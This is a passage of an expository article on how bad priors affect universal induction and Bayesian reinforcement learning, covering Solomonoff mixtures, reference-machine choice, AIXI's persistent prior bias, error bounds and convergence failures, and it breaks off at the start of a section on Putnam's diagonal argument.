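# Bad priors in universal induction and Bayesian reinforcement learning

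## Universal predictors and agents, and the priors they start from

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction in which a learner considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Solomonoff (1964) proposed the first version in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. The learner is Bayesian. It starts by giving each hypothesis a probability, called its prior, and as data arrive it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that fit them. Bayesian reinforcement learning applies the same updating to an agent, which also chooses actions and receives rewards. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined the two in a theoretical agent, AIXI. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI exactly, but researchers study them as ideals to find out what learning could achieve if computing power were no obstacle.

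A universal learner gives some probability to everything computable, so if it only predicts, enough data will generally correct a bad prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that swapping one standard universal prior for another changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence by at most a constant. They proved that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. An agent that acts on its prior may never take the actions that would correct it, so, in their words, "the bias of AIXI's prior is retained indefinitely". Depending on its starting weights, such an agent can stay wrong forever even if the truth was among its hypotheses from the start.

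### Mixtures and how they learn

Take a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis ν is a rule that gives a probability ν(x) to every finite sequence x of observations. The learner attaches a prior weight w(ν) to each one, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and predicts with the weighted average

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x).

This average is the Bayesian mixture, ξ. The list of hypotheses may be infinite, but it must be countable, because uncountably many positive weights cannot have a finite sum. The learner's probability that symbol a comes after x is ξ(xa)/ξ(x).

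*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) writes the same sum as a rule for updating the weights, which shows the learning more plainly. After each observation e, the rule multiplies w(ν) by ν(e)/ξ(e). A hypothesis gains weight if it gave e a higher probability than the average, ξ(e), and loses weight if it gave e a lower one.

Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair or that it is bent and lands heads four times in five. The learner starts with weight 0.99 on "fair" and 0.01 on "bent", and the coin is in fact bent. Before the first toss, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.503. The coin lands heads, and the weight on "bent" rises only to 0.01 × 0.8 / 0.503, or about 0.016. But each head multiplies the odds of "bent" against "fair" by 1.6 and each tail multiplies them by 0.4, so ten tosses with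 eight heads multiply them by almost 6.9. If the coin keeps to that proportion, the weight on "bent" is 0.06 after ten tosses, 0.32 after twenty, 0.77 after thirty and 0.96 after forty.

If the prior weight on "bent" is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, "bent" overtakes "fair" after about 72 tosses instead of about 24. The delay grows only logarithmically as the weight shrinks, so a very bad prior can still do little lasting damage to a learner that only observes.

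But if a hypothesis starts with a weight of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because every update multiplies the old weight by something, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. A prior is universal when it gives every hypothesis in the class a positive weight. The mixture then has a property called dominance, which much of the theory relies on: ξ(x) ≥ w(ν)ν(x) for every ν in the class and every x. This holds because w(ν)ν(x) is one of the terms in the sum that defines ξ(x), and none of the other terms is negative.

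### Putting every program on the list

Solomonoff proposed filling the list with everything computable. The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, a device that reads symbols from a tape and writes symbols according to a finite table of rules. Any such machine becomes a hypothesis about data if its input is a stream of fair coin tosses. The probability of a sequence x is then the chance that the machine's output begins with x. Young (2026) illustrates this with two simple machines in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. One copies its input to its output, so it gives every sequence of n bits probability 2^(−n), which is the hypothesis of a fair coin. The other ignores its input and prints zeros forever, so it gives a run of n zeros probability 1 for every n.

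A universal Turing machine U can imitate any other Turing machine T, because there is a binary string that makes U behave as T once U has read it. With one universal machine U chosen as the reference machine, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) measures how complicated a string x is by the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt. A string of a million zeros has a short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. The complexity K(ν) of a hypothesis ν is the complexity of its number in a list of all the hypotheses.

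The usual universal prior gives each hypothesis ν the weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that is ten bits more complex than its rival starts with 1/1024 of the rival's weight. The weights sum to at most 1 because K is defined using machines on which no complete program is the beginning of another.

Solomonoff also had a more direct construction. Feed the universal machine itself with coin tosses, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x:

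M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|).

The sum runs over the programs p that make U print something beginning with x, counting each p only up to the bit at which x is complete. A given program of |p| bits comes up by chance with probability 2^(−|p|), so short programs contribute most. Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied the exact framework around 1970, according to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026).

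Some machines print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more, so the probabilities of x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability of x. A rule that may lose probability like this is called a semimeasure. The theory admits semimeasures because no program can list exactly the computable hypotheses that lose no probability, but a program can easily list all the machines. The hypotheses on this larger list are "lower semicomputable", which means that a program can approximate their values from below but may never determine how close it is. Leike and Hutter regard semimeasures as mainly a technical device, and the argument about bad priors depends little on them.

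Any predictor that learns every computable sequence must be incomputable, which is why the theory serves as an ideal rather than a practical method. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the correct bit the higher probability, so it never learns the sequence.

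### Choosing a machine is choosing weights

Both constructions depend on the reference machine. There are infinitely many universal machines, and a program that is short on one may be long on another. In 1964, Solomonoff discussed how much his probabilities depended on the exact machine.

Feeding a universal machine with coin tosses is no less arbitrary than writing down weights by hand. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two procedures yield exactly the same set of priors. The argument in one direction starts from the fact that a program for the universal machine U consists of a codeword that names some machine T, followed by a program for T. Random bits begin with a given codeword of length l with probability 2^(−l), so U fed with coin tosses is already a mixture in which T has weight 2^(−l).

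Conversely, for any universal mixture, we can build a universal machine that reproduces its weights. If the mixture gives machine T the weight 5/8, which is 1/2 + 1/8, we assign T two codewords, one of one bit and one of three, and we do the same for every other machine on the list. (A single machine's coin-toss probabilities can differ from its 2^(−K) mixture, but both are universal mixtures.) *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) strengthens the result by showing that the list of hypotheses can stay fixed while only the weights vary. Objecting to a bad machine is therefore the same as objecting to a bad prior. Sterkenburg reports that many researchers see the freedom to choose the machine or prior as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory.

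A lemma by Leike and Hutter shows how freely a universal prior can be chosen. If ξ is a universal mixture with lower semicomputable weights and ρ is any hypothesis in the class, then 0.01ξ + 0.99ρ is also a universal mixture. The new prior puts at least 99 per cent of its weight on one arbitrarily chosen hypothesis, but it still counts as universal because every hypothesis has a positive weight. The definition sets no lower limit on how small a weight may be.

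### Adding actions

Unlike a predictor, an agent influences what it sees. In the standard model, at each time step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions move its motors and whose observations come from its cameras, while a human supervisor may provide the reward. The history is the record of all past actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that chooses an action for every history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. This definition allows an environment to contain traps, which are parts that the agent can enter but never leave.

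The mixture carries over with one change:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

Here each e is an observation together with its reward. The actions a come after the double bar because they are inputs, to which the hypotheses assign no probability. Only the observations and rewards that follow the agent's actual actions change the weights.

Comparing policies requires a single number that summarizes all future rewards. An infinite sum of rewards may diverge, so the reward at step t is multiplied by a discount γₜ, with the discounts chosen to have a finite sum. The value of a policy in an environment is the expected sum of discounted future rewards, divided by the sum of the remaining discounts. This division keeps the value between 0 and 1. The value is 1 if the agent is certain to receive reward 1 forever, and 0 if it is in a trap where the reward is always 0.

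The discount also determines how far ahead the agent needs to look. Leike defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction ε of the remaining discount. With the common choice γₜ = 0.99^t and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps whatever the agent's age. With γₜ = 1/t² and the same ε, it is about 99 times the agent's current age, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. If the discounts are zero after some step m, the agent has a finite lifetime, and nothing after m affects its choices.

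AIXI is the policy with the highest value in a universal mixture ξ over the lower semicomputable environments, where each environment ν usually has weight 2^(−K(ν)). To choose an action, it works through every possible future, averaging over what the environment might return with the probabilities in ξ and taking the best option wherever the next move is its own. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that AIXI has the highest expected reward of any agent when averaged over all environments with the prior's weights, though it doesn't collect the highest reward in each one. Its optimality is relative to the prior, and a different reference machine gives a different prior and therefore a different AIXI.

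A toy example with two environments shows how the weights affect an agent's decision. The agent stands before a closed door and, in both environments, receives reward 0.5 at every step while it stays there. Opening the door leads to reward 1 forever in the first environment and reward 0 forever in the second, and the agent cannot go back. A policy's value in the mixture is the average of its values in the two environments, using their current weights. If the first environment has weight 0.6, opening the door is worth 0.6, so the agent opens it. If it has weight 0.4, opening is worth only 0.4, so the agent stays. Staying produces the same observations and rewards in both environments, so the weights never change and the agent never opens the door. If the first environment is the true one, the agent loses half the available reward at every step because its prior was slightly off.

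The agent in this example is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher value under the agent's own mixture. Full universal priors allow far more extreme cases. One is the "dogmatic prior" of Leike and Hutter, under which the agent expects any departure from one chosen policy to be disastrous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites it as a notable example of a universal prior that keeps AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

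### Three things that go by the name of bias

Writers on this subject use "bias" to mean unequal starting weights, errors made while learning, or errors that never end, and confusing these meanings makes the arguments hard to follow.

Every universal prior favours some hypotheses over others, because infinitely many positive weights with a finite sum cannot all be equal. This is not a defect in itself. Sterkenburg argues that every learning method a computer can run must have such preferences, and that the useful question is which data they suit.

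The coin example showed errors made while learning. For about two dozen tosses, the learner's forecasts stayed closer to those of a fair coin than to those of the bent one, until the data outweighed the prior. A learner can make very many such errors. Young notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the bound on a universal predictor's total error arbitrarily large. The bound is still finite for any fixed machine and any computable source of data.

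The agent at the door is wrong about the value of an action that it does not take, and more time does not correct the error. Its forecasts do not reveal the error either, because it expects a reward of 0.5 at every step and always receives exactly that.

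## What a bad prior costs a predictor

A predictor cannot get stuck like the agent at the door, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. If the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, a bad prior adds only a finite amount to the predictor's total loss, and a short calculation gives an upper bound.

### The bound on extra loss

We can measure the damage a bad prior does by scoring the predictor's forecasts, commonly with log loss. If the predictor gave probability p to the symbol that came next, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 if the predictor was certain of the symbol, 1 bit if p was 1/2, and about 10 bits if p was 1/1000.

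Adding up logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, and the product of all the successive forecasts is the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence x. So the mixture's total loss on x is −log₂ ξ(x). A forecaster who had used a single hypothesis ν from the start would have paid −log₂ ν(x). By dominance, ξ(x) is at least w(ν)ν(x), and taking logarithms of both sides gives

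−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) − log₂ w(ν).

The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds ν's by at most −log₂ w(ν) bits, however long the sequence. For a hypothesis with prior weight 2^(−20), the limit is 20 bits. Sterkenburg points out that this holds on every sequence. The proof doesn't assume that any hypothesis in the class is true, so the bound also applies to whichever hypothesis turns out to forecast best.

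The learner in the previous section's bent-coin example comes close to the limit. After 40 tosses with 32 heads, a forecaster who knew that the coin was bent would have a total log loss of 28.88 bits. The learner, which started with weight 0.01 on "bent", has a total loss of 35.46 bits. The excess is 6.58 bits, and the limit on the excess is −log₂ 0.01, or 6.64 bits. With a starting weight of one in a million, the limit would be 19.93 bits.

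### Counting errors

A simpler version of the argument doesn't use logarithmic loss. Suppose that every hypothesis is deterministic, so it predicts a definite next bit, and the learner discards it after its first mistake. The learner predicts by weighted majority, choosing the bit whose surviving hypotheses have the greater total weight.

Each time the learner errs, hypotheses holding at least half of the remaining weight were wrong and are eliminated. The total weight is at most 1 at the start, so at most 2^(−m) remains after m errors. The true hypothesis is never wrong, so its weight w is part of what remains. Hence w ≤ 2^(−m), and the number of errors m is at most log₂(1/w). If the true hypothesis has weight 2^(−20), the learner makes at most 20 errors. Even under a terrible prior that gives it weight 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), the learner makes at most 1000.

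Leike extends the argument to mixtures in which only the true hypothesis must be deterministic and the others can be stochastic. When the mixture predicts a wrong symbol, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so each error at least halves the probability it assigns to the true sequence. By dominance, that probability never falls below w. In Solomonoff's M, any program p that generates the sequence always contributes 2^(−|p|) to that probability, so M makes at most |p| errors, or at most 500 if p is 500 bits long.

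The halving argument counts only outright errors, but a similar limit applies to the probability the mixture assigns to wrong symbols. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that when the truth is deterministic, these probabilities sum to at most ln(1/w) over the whole sequence, or about 13.9 for a weight of 2^(−20). An infinite sum of probabilities can stay finite only if its terms shrink to zero, so the mixture eventually assigns probability close to 1 to each correct next symbol, and even to long runs of correct symbols.

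For sequences of bits, no method can improve on the error bound in general. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) explains that the learner gains at most one bit of information about its environment at each step. For example, a learner might give equal weight to 2^20 hypotheses, one for each string of 20 bits followed by zeros. Before each of the first 20 bits, half of the remaining weight is on hypotheses that predict 0 and half is on hypotheses that predict 1. Whatever rule the learner uses to choose, there is one hypothesis that, if true, makes it get all 20 bits wrong.

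On other sequences the bound is far too pessimistic. Chernov et al. consider a sequence in which every symbol is the same picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel. If the picture has no pattern that would shorten its description, its complexity is about 6.3 million bits. The standard bound then allows millions of errors, although any reasonable predictor will expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Chernov et al. proved a bound on future errors that depends on how much information about the truth is missing from the data so far, plus a term for the complexity of the data's length. The first picture supplies nearly all the missing information, so the universal predictor makes only a small, constant number of further errors.

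### When the truth involves chance

Someone who knows that a coin lands heads four times in five will still predict about one toss in five wrong. When the truth is random like this, counting errors no longer works, because even the best predictor makes infinitely many. We can instead compare the learner's forecast with the true probability.

In 1978, Solomonoff published a bound on the total error of M's predictions. The error at each step is the sum, over all possible symbols, of the squared difference between the probability M gives the symbol and its true probability under μ. The expected total over all steps is at most K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the complexity of μ. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using Solomonoff's method on long sequences of low complexity. For a mixture with arbitrary weights, the bound is ln(1/w(μ)), where w(μ) is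 the weight given to μ.

The bound also limits how often a forecast about a bit can be wrong by 0.1 or more. Each such forecast adds at least 0.02 to the total, because the probabilities of 0 and 1 are both off by at least 0.1. If the truth has weight 2^(−20), the bound is 13.9, so the expected number of such forecasts over an infinite sequence is at most 693. With a weight of 2^(−1000), it is at most about 34,700.

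Leike also bounds how many more wrong calls the learner makes than a forecaster who knows the truth. The expected excess grows at most like the square root of the informed forecaster's number of errors, so it becomes a vanishing fraction of them. This growth comes from symbols that are close to a fair toss, where a tiny error in the forecast can make the learner predict the less likely symbol. If the true probabilities stay at least ε away from 1/2, the expected excess is at most ln(1/w)/ε. For the bent coin, ε is 0.3, so any mixture that gives the coin a prior weight of 2^(−20) makes at most about 46 extra wrong calls in expectation.

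The Bayesian consistency theorem states that if the truth μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, then the mixture's forecasts converge to those of μ with μ-probability 1. It follows from a theorem on the merging of opinions that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Their theorem requires that any event to which the learner gives probability 0 also has true probability 0, which is a weaker condition than dominance. The convergence they proved covers every statement about the whole infinite future, not just the next symbol.

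Leike illustrates this with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. A learner sees only finitely many ravens, so no amount of data can prove the hypothesis. But if the true distribution never produces a raven of another colour, the learner's probability that all ravens are black converges to 1.

In the theorem, "with probability 1" means that the set of sequences on which the learner fails has probability 0 under the true distribution. Such sequences can still exist. A fair coin, for example, could in principle land heads forever. On that sequence, the probability a universal mixture gives to heads would approach 1, while the true probability stayed at 1/2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a fair coin gives that sequence probability 0.

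Leike reports a result by Lattimore and Hutter that M can also fail to converge on some sequences that pass every computable test of randomness, although these too have a total probability of 0. All of these convergence results assume that the prior gives the truth positive weight, so a learner whose class leaves out the truth may never recover.

### What changing the machine does to the bounds

Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing prior weights, so the bounds above also limit the harm that a badly chosen machine can do to a predictor. The invariance theorem makes this precise. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

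K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. When U runs the interpreter followed by V's shortest program for x, it prints x. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which depends on the two machines but not on x. If the interpreter is 1000 bits long, switching from V to U adds at most 1000 to the bound on the total number of errors over the infinite future.

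*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* similarly compares the usual universal prior with any other computable prior w′. Up to a constant, K(μ) is at most −log₂ w′(μ) plus the complexity of w′. A predictor that uses the universal prior instead of one tailored to the problem therefore loses at most about as many bits as it takes to describe the tailored prior.

The constant c in the invariance theorem can be arbitrarily large. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that for any string x, however complex, some universal machine gives x a complexity of 1. Such a machine is easy to build from an ordinary universal machine U. If the first input bit is 1, the new machine prints x and halts. If it is 0, the machine passes the rest of its input to U. The new machine is still universal, and no string's complexity is more than one bit higher on it than on U. But if x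 is the record of a million coin tosses, an interpreter that makes U imitate the new machine has to contain that record, so it is about a million bits long.

We can also construct a universal machine that is bad in general. It passes its input to U only if the input begins with a thousand zeros, and otherwise prints something useless. Anything U can describe then needs a description a thousand bits longer, unless it matches a useless output, and the bound on errors rises accordingly. Requiring a million zeros would raise the bound further, and the machine would still be universal. The *Treatise* treats such constructions as pathological and assumes that the reference machine is "natural", but acknowledges that the term has no rigorous definition.

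How much the choice of machine matters depends on whether we make it before or after we look at the data. If we fix two machines first and then let the sequence grow, the difference between them shrinks per symbol. A gap of 1000 bits, spread over a million symbols, is a thousandth of a bit per symbol. But if the sequence comes first, Sterkenburg notes, the probabilities that two universal priors give it can differ by any factor. For example, an ordinary universal prior gives a record of 1000 coin tosses a probability of roughly 2^(−1000), but the prior of a machine with this record built in gives it at least 1/2.

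The same method lets us choose the next prediction. If we build the record followed by a 1 into the machine, then after the 1000 tosses its prior gives a probability close to 1 that the next bit is 1, and building in a final 0 instead makes 0 almost certain. Finite data alone therefore don't determine what a universal learner predicts. McQueen and Müller (2026) face this problem in *Realism about the external world*, where they discuss a theory in which algorithmic probability determines what an observer will experience next. The theory counts only claims that hold for every universal machine, and they have to add that the machine must stay fixed as more bits come in.

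The problem appears even when the data are a run of zeros. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), a "natural" machine makes "all zeros" simpler than "zeros up to some point, then ones", but a "gruesome" machine reverses the order. "Gruesome" refers to the predicate "grue" from the philosophy of induction, which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) defines as green until the year 2020 and blue thereafter. In a language that has "grue" as a basic word, the rule that emeralds will change colour is shorter than the rule that they will stay green.

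The usual reply is that the two machines' predictions converge as data accumulate, and they do with probability 1 if the data come from a computable distribution. Sterkenburg adds that for any two universal priors of Solomonoff's kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

### Errors without dates

A gruesome prior also shows that the error bound gives little information about when errors occur. In one example, the true sequence is zeros forever. The prior gives this hypothesis a weight of 2^(−20) and divides the rest among twenty switching rules. Rule k predicts zeros for k million steps and ones from then on, and has weight 2^(−k), so the weights add up to 1.

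For the first million steps, every hypothesis predicts 0. The learner is always right, and its weights don't change because the data favour no hypothesis. At step 1,000,001, rule 1, which holds half of the weight, predicts 1, and all the other hypotheses predict 0. If the learner breaks ties in favour of 1, it makes its first error, rule 1 is eliminated, and the remaining weights double. Rule 2 now holds half of the weight, and the same thing happens again a million steps later.

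| After step | Errors so far | Weight on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | about 1 in 1,050,000 |
| 1,000,001 | 1 | about 1 in 524,000 |
| 10,000,001 | 10 | 1 in 1024 |
| 19,000,001 | 19 | 1 in 2 |
| 20,000,001 | 20 | 1 |

The learner makes exactly the 20 errors that the halving argument allows. At each error the mixture gave the correct symbol probability 1/2, so its total log loss is 20 bits, also exactly the limit. Between one error and the next, it makes 999,999 correct predictions. The weight of the truth limits the number of errors but not how late they come. If the rules switch every billion steps instead of every million, the learner still makes 20 errors, but the last one comes after 20 billion steps.

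This class has only 21 members, but a universal prior can behave in the same way. One such prior keeps the twenty switching rules but gives the last 2^(−20) of the weight to an ordinary universal prior instead of to the truth alone, so every computable hypothesis has positive weight. The learner makes all 20 errors even without the unlucky tie-breaking, because the ordinary prior gives a long run of zeros a probability slightly below 1, which leaves each switching rule with a strict majority of the weight when its turn comes. After the last rule drops out, the learner forecasts as the ordinary prior would.

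After a million steps, this learner has made no errors, yet it assigns the truth a probability of one in a million or less. A long run of successes is therefore weak evidence that a universal learner has overcome its prior, unless we know that the rival hypotheses have already disagreed about the data. Chernov and colleagues remark that the universality of M rules out useful statements about its accuracy at any particular time. They contrast this with simple classes of independent, identically distributed data, where the error after n observations typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, likewise describes the bounds for Solomonoff's model as strong for total and future errors but weak for the error at any single step.

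Ordinary universal priors show a milder form of the same effect. With weights of 2^(−K), a rule that switches at step n has a weight of roughly 2^(−K(n)), and some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. The probability that the predictor assigns to the next zero therefore drops again at such steps, however many zeros came before. Leike concludes that the probability M assigns to the correct symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. This means no program can compute, for each threshold below 1, a step after which that probability stays above the threshold.

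## When a predictor never recovers from its prior

The guarantees for predictors don't apply if the true hypothesis has zero prior weight, and even when its weight is positive, they allow exceptions with probability 0. A predictor that runs on a real computer also has to leave out some computable hypotheses. In each of these cases, a predictor can stay wrong forever, even though it sees every symbol regardless of its forecasts.

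### A truth outside the class

Suppose the learner from the earlier coin example still considers only "fair" and "bent" (heads four times in five), but the actual coin lands heads three times in five. A run of 100 tosses with 60 heads divides the odds of "bent" against "fair" by about 4,700. The learner becomes almost certain that the coin is fair and keeps assigning heads a probability of about 0.5, however many tosses it sees.

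Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to the posterior, the updated weights, when no hypothesis is true. Under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that Berk calls the asymptotic carrier. For independent observations, this set consists of the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy. The relative entropy between the truth μ and a hypothesis ν is

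D(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(a) log₂(μ(a)/ν(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible symbols a. It is the average extra log loss per symbol from forecasting with ν instead of μ. For the coin above, it is 0.029 bits for "fair" and 0.151 bits for "bent". Over many tosses, "fair" therefore gains about 0.122 bits per toss on "bent", and no starting weight above zero can hold out against that. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to far larger classes.

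The hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy need not have the closest probabilities. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.655, that probability is nearer to 0.8 than to 0.5, but the learner still settles on "fair" because "fair" is closer in relative entropy whenever the true probability is below about 0.661. The learner's total log loss stays within a fixed number of bits of the better hypothesis's loss, as always. But when the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, "fair" loses 29 more bits per thousand tosses than the true probability would, so the learner's total excess loss over the truth grows without limit.

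Berk also showed that the posterior may never settle. Suppose that the coin is fair and the learner's only hypotheses, with equal weights, are that heads has probability 0.3 or 0.7. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.7 against 0.3 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same number. The odds therefore depend only on the lead of heads over tails, which eventually exceeds any limit in both directions. A lead of six gives one hypothesis a weight of 99.4 per cent. After 10,000 tosses a lead of 100 either way is typical, and the odds are then more than 10^36 to 1. The learner keeps switching forever between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

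A universal class leaves out only incomputable hypotheses, and leaving out some of them does little harm. If a coin's probability of heads is an incomputable number, a simple computable rule can still forecast from the frequency of heads so far. After a million tosses, its total log loss is only about 11 bits higher than that of someone who knows the probability. The universal mixture's total loss is at most a constant higher than this rule's, so its average error shrinks to zero.

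For some other incomputable truths, the universal mixture M predicts no better than guessing. We can define such a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which M gives a probability of 1/2 or less. M's log loss on the first n bits is then at least n, and guessing would lose exactly n. But the log-loss bound implies that no hypothesis in the class beats guessing by more than a fixed number of bits, since M would otherwise have done better too. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which conceded that induction might fail and claimed only that it succeeds whenever any method can.

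### When only the truth's neighbours have weight

A coin's probability of heads can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are uncountably many possible coins, and only countably many of them can have positive weight. A prior over all of them usually spreads its probability smoothly, so each coin, including the true one, has weight zero. The learner can still succeed if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, which here means the coins within any margin of the true probability, however small. David Freedman proved in 1963 that this condition is enough for independent observations with finitely many possible outcomes.

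Freedman also proved that such a prior can fail when the number of possible outcomes is infinite. In his example, the data come from a geometric distribution, which describes how many tries it takes to succeed when each try has the same chance of success, here 1/4. His prior excludes no neighbourhood of the true distribution but leads the learner to the geometric distribution with chance 3/4.

A simpler construction shows how this can happen. A source emits whole numbers independently, and each one exceeds k with probability 1/√(k+1). The number 1 comes up about 29 per cent of the time, but enormous numbers are also fairly common. The prior puts weight 1/2 on a false hypothesis Q, which says that the source emits a 1 half of the time and otherwise follows its true distribution. Under Q, the number 1 comes up about 65 per cent of the time. The rest of the prior is divided among truncated copies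 of the true distribution. Copy k has weight 2^(−(k+1)), gives no probability to numbers above k, and keeps the true proportions among the rest. These copies come as close to the true distribution as we like. For example, copy 9,999 gives every event a probability within 0.01 of the true one.

But a single number above k eliminates copy k. After 100 draws, the largest number is more likely than not to exceed 20,000, in which case the surviving copies have a total prior weight below 2^(−20,000). One draw can raise a surviving copy's weight relative to Q by a factor of only about 2, so 100 draws can raise it by a factor of at most about 2^101. As the draws continue, the largest number grows roughly with the square of the number of draws, and the surviving copies lose still more weight relative to Q. The learner becomes certain that 1 comes up 65 per cent of the time, although it actually comes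 up 29 per cent of the time.

The copies give events nearly the same probabilities as the truth does, but their relative entropy from it is infinite because each copy gives probability zero to numbers that do occur. A countable class with positive weights avoids the problem, since the truth has its own weight and doesn't depend on nearby hypotheses. If the prior in this example gave the true source even a weight of 2^(−500), the source would gain about 0.37 bits per draw on Q and overtake it after roughly 1,340 draws.

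In 1965 Freedman showed that, with infinitely many outcomes, failure is typical in a topological sense. The combinations of truth and prior for which the learner succeeds form a "meagre" set, which is small in the way that the rational numbers are small among the real numbers. This result has little bearing on the priors statisticians choose. But in 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found failures with priors that look reasonable.

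Their learner repeatedly measures a fixed quantity, knowing only that the measurement errors are distributed symmetrically. Its prior for the quantity is a bell curve. Its prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve. As long as no two errors have the same size, the learner estimates the quantity as if the errors followed the Cauchy curve. If the errors actually cluster tightly around +2 and −2, two values fit the measurements equally well under that assumption, about 1.7 above and 1.7 below the true value. The estimate swings between them forever, much as Berk's posterior can, even though the average of the measurements would converge to the true value.

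### Sequences on which universal predictors fail

Even when the truth has positive weight, the predictor can fail on sequences of probability 0, such as an endless run of heads from a fair coin. This failure doesn't count against the predictor, because such a run doesn't look like fair coin flips. A harder question is whether the predictor succeeds on every sequence that does look like fair coin flips.

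Under the standard definition, due to Per Martin-Löf, a sequence is random for a fair coin if it passes every test of randomness that a program could carry out. Equivalently, there is a constant c such that, for every n, M gives the first n bits at most c times the fair coin's probability of 2^(−n). In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) constructed a universal predictor that fails on one of these sequences.

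The construction starts from any universal M and defines a sequence α bit by bit. The nth bit is 0 if M assigns probability at most 2^(−n) to the earlier bits followed by 0, and 1 otherwise. When the bit is 1, the continuation with 0 has probability greater than 2^(−n). Since the earlier bits have probability at most 2^(−(n−1)), less than 2^(−n) is left for the continuation with 1. In both cases M assigns the first n bits of α probability at most 2^(−n), so α is random.

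No program can compute α, but a program can approximate it with guesses that only move later in alphabetical order, because as its estimates of M rise, it sometimes has to change a 0 in its guess to a 1. The program can therefore list strings that come before α without ever withdrawing one. Hutter and Muchnik use this to define a hypothesis ν that spreads its probability evenly over the sequences before α and gives none to those after it. Wherever α has a 0, a 1 in its place would give a sequence that comes after α, so ν predicts the 0 with probability 1.

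Mixing eight parts of ν with one part of M gives a new universal predictor, because M's share gives every hypothesis a positive weight. Whenever α has a 0 followed by a 1, which happens at about a quarter of all positions, the new predictor gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3. A fair coin gives it 1/2, so the forecasts never converge to the truth. These particular errors lower the predictor's log loss, since the 0 does occur. But α is random, so the predictor can't gain more than a fixed factor overall, and it has to give other bits of α probabilities below 1/2 to offset the gains.

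Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, showed that every universal mixture fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence, so the problem isn't limited to priors that look contrived, like this one, which gives ν a weight of 8/9. They remark that if some mixture had converged on all such sequences, that might have been a reason to prefer it to the others. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended Hutter and Muchnik's argument from the fair coin to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition. Hutter and Muchnik found a predictor that converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences, but it doesn't dominate every hypothesis in the class, and Lattimore and Hutter note that its speed of convergence is unknown.

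*Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) proves that any two of Solomonoff's predictors disagree forever on some sequences. None of these sequences is computable, because both predictors converge to the correct bits on any computable sequence.

The exceptional sequences matter little if the data come from a computable source, because any such source produces them with probability 0. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* treats them as a normal feature of Bayesian convergence theorems rather than a special fault of Solomonoff's. But the results do refute the stronger claim that universal predictors must agree in the long run on all possible data.

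### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can run the ideal predictor discussed so far. A computable predictor has a worse problem, because there is a computable sequence that it never learns. Putnam showed this in 1963 in an argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought formal rules for how far evidence supports a hypothesis.

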